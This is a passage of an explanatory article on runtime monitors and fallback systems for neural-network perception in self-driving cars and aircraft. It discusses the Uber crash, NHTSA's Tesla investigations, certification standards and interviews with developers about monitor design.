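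The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and by the end of that delay the crash was unavoidable. The driver, who was supposed to be the fallback, had been looking away from the road.

A rule that checks whether an object's class stays consistent, like those researchers later wrote in temporal logic, could have raised an alarm much earlier. The class first changed more than five seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres per hour. With the brakes of the example car, it would have needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in just over two seconds at that speed. However, the rule would have helped only if the car had then braked for an object of uncertain class, and Uber's delay was designed to prevent such braking.

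The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber disabled during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 16 kilometres per hour in the other three. The simulations are Volvo's own, but they suggest that a simpler channel with its own sensors would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

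### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

A US investigation of Tesla concerns a more basic monitor that detects when the cameras no longer give usable images. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and it initially covered about 2.4 million cars with the driving software Tesla calls Full Self-Driving, according to the Xinhua news agency (新华社's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026)).

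By July 2026, NHTSA's investigation of Tesla covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal and another causing an injury. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 citing Electrek, reports that sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras. The case had reached engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The agency gave Tesla until 12 August to provide material related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had begun removing the forward radar from its cars in 2021.

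NHTSA is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the alert for degraded performance, which went from red with a sound to yellow and silent. In a system that hands control to a person, the design of the alert is part of the monitor. If the software correctly detects glare but the driver overlooks the warning, the effect is the same as if the software had missed the glare.

The investigation was apparently still open on 5 December 2026, when *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) described it as continuing. Software wrote that article from public information, so it is weak evidence. The article also says that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended relying on cameras by arguing that conflicting sensors confuse the system and create more risk than they remove. The theory of diagnosing faulty sensors shows that a system needs a rule for resolving such conflicts. But a car with only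 cameras can't check them against another kind of sensor, and it has nothing else to fall back on in dense glare. Nine crashes don't show how often the cameras fail or how radar would have performed in the same places.

Two other NHTSA investigations concern different kinds of error. One, from October 2025, covers 2.88 million Teslas and includes six reports of cars that entered junctions on a red light and hit other vehicles. Radar would not have detected the colour of the light. The other, which covered 695,000 cars, began in 2022 after complaints of unexpected braking. NHTSA closed it in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This is some evidence that false alarms can be tolerable, at least in cars whose drivers can override the brakes.

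### A conventional stack beside the network

Nvidia, which supplies driving software as well as chips, advertises a system combining both approaches. In January 2026, it described its system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end network that drives the car, with a "classical safety stack" running in parallel as a guardrail. This describes the design but is not evidence of how many of the network's errors the safety stack catches or how often it intervenes unnecessarily.

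The value of such a stack depends mainly on where it gets its list of road users. If a learned detector produces the list from the same camera images, both stacks may miss the same pedestrian. A list based on lidar or radar geometry would make the stack more like Perception Simplex.

### What assessors ask for

Aviation already has a standard for this kind of architecture, ASTM F3269, which covers drones that contain functions too complex to verify. It applies the simplex principle, in which separately certified software decides when to switch from the untrusted function to a trusted fallback. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of the US aviation regulator and Boeing, explain the reasoning behind the standard's second revision.

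Cofer explains why this architecture appeals to aircraft engineers. The software standard, DO-178C, requires confidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement, but they can't do this with a network's weights. The architecture allows the network to have unintended behavior as long as the monitor keeps it from affecting safety. Engineers then have to prove that the monitor and the fallback are reliable.

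The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leaves more room for judgement. As He and Schumann summarise its 2021 guidance, applicants must determine whether their evidence about the training process and the network's explainability is sufficient. If not, they must add a further layer of protection, such as a monitor. The second edition, published in 2024, covers more advanced applications. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements the existing safety standards and deals specifically with artificial intelligence, including its safety after deployment.

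Bloomfield and colleagues go into more detail in their templates for safety arguments, which they wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A safety case in this style starts with a claim, such as "the sensor and its monitor are adequately safe", and breaks it down until evidence can support each part. The monitor has three kinds of guard:

- An environment guard checks for conditions in which the network is known to perform badly, such as darkness.
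- A health guard checks the network itself, for example by testing whether small changes to the input alter its answer.
- A behaviour guard checks whether inputs and outputs stay within specified limits.

The developer has to argue that the guards detect a departure from safe operation in time, that the recovery action works, and that no common cause makes the network and the guard fail together. Bloomfield and colleagues also held workshops with outside experts to collect "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim. Two of these are that guards that trigger too readily can make the wider system unsafe, and that the same situations may be difficult for both the sensor and the guard.

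They advise against machine learning in the guards, because a guard needs more assurance than the component it checks. That is sound advice where a conventional guard exists. One plausible claim they give as an example is that a GPS guard reduces false detections of traffic lights by 80 per cent, presumably by checking whether there is a light at that location. But they concede that behaviour guards may be impractical for the outputs of learned components, because the limits are hard to define. Their template therefore requires the developer to show that the monitor is feasible, which may be the hardest claim in the case to establish when the monitor has to catch missed pedestrians.

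### What developers say about their monitors

Developers describe some of the same difficulties, and one that technical papers rarely mention. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners and researchers from five companies for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. The companies' businesses included cars, telecommunications and industrial cameras.

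Four interviewees said they could treat the network only as a black box because they had no access to its inner states. One of them, a developer and test engineer for automated driving, said the supplier would not reveal the details. In such cases, contractual restrictions make an activation monitor impossible, even if research on neurons advances. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding such restrictive protection of intellectual property.

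Five interviewees had trouble defining what a monitor should measure. A functional safety manager said that everyone considers confidence important, but asked what could go wrong. Others said that a car has little spare computing power and that a second check also rejects some correct detections, which lowers the whole system's performance.

Five interviewees also said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One said that ISO 26262 provides numerical failure rates for hardware but only process requirements for software. These complaints predate ISO/PAS 8800, so the guidance may have improved. Companies had often dealt with the problem by making a conventional monitor responsible for safety. A developer of perception systems objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor instead", and thought that the model and monitor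 should provide it together.

The objection has a solid technical basis, although ten interviews can't show how common these views are, and many of the published quotations come from a single person. If the safety case depends entirely on the monitor, the monitor has to catch nearly every dangerous error, and existing monitors can do that only for facts that another sensor can measure. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the network and the monitor. The monitor could then be simpler and intervene less, but the developers would have to state safety requirements for the network and therefore for its training data. Their interviewees did not know how to do that either. One was told to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant.
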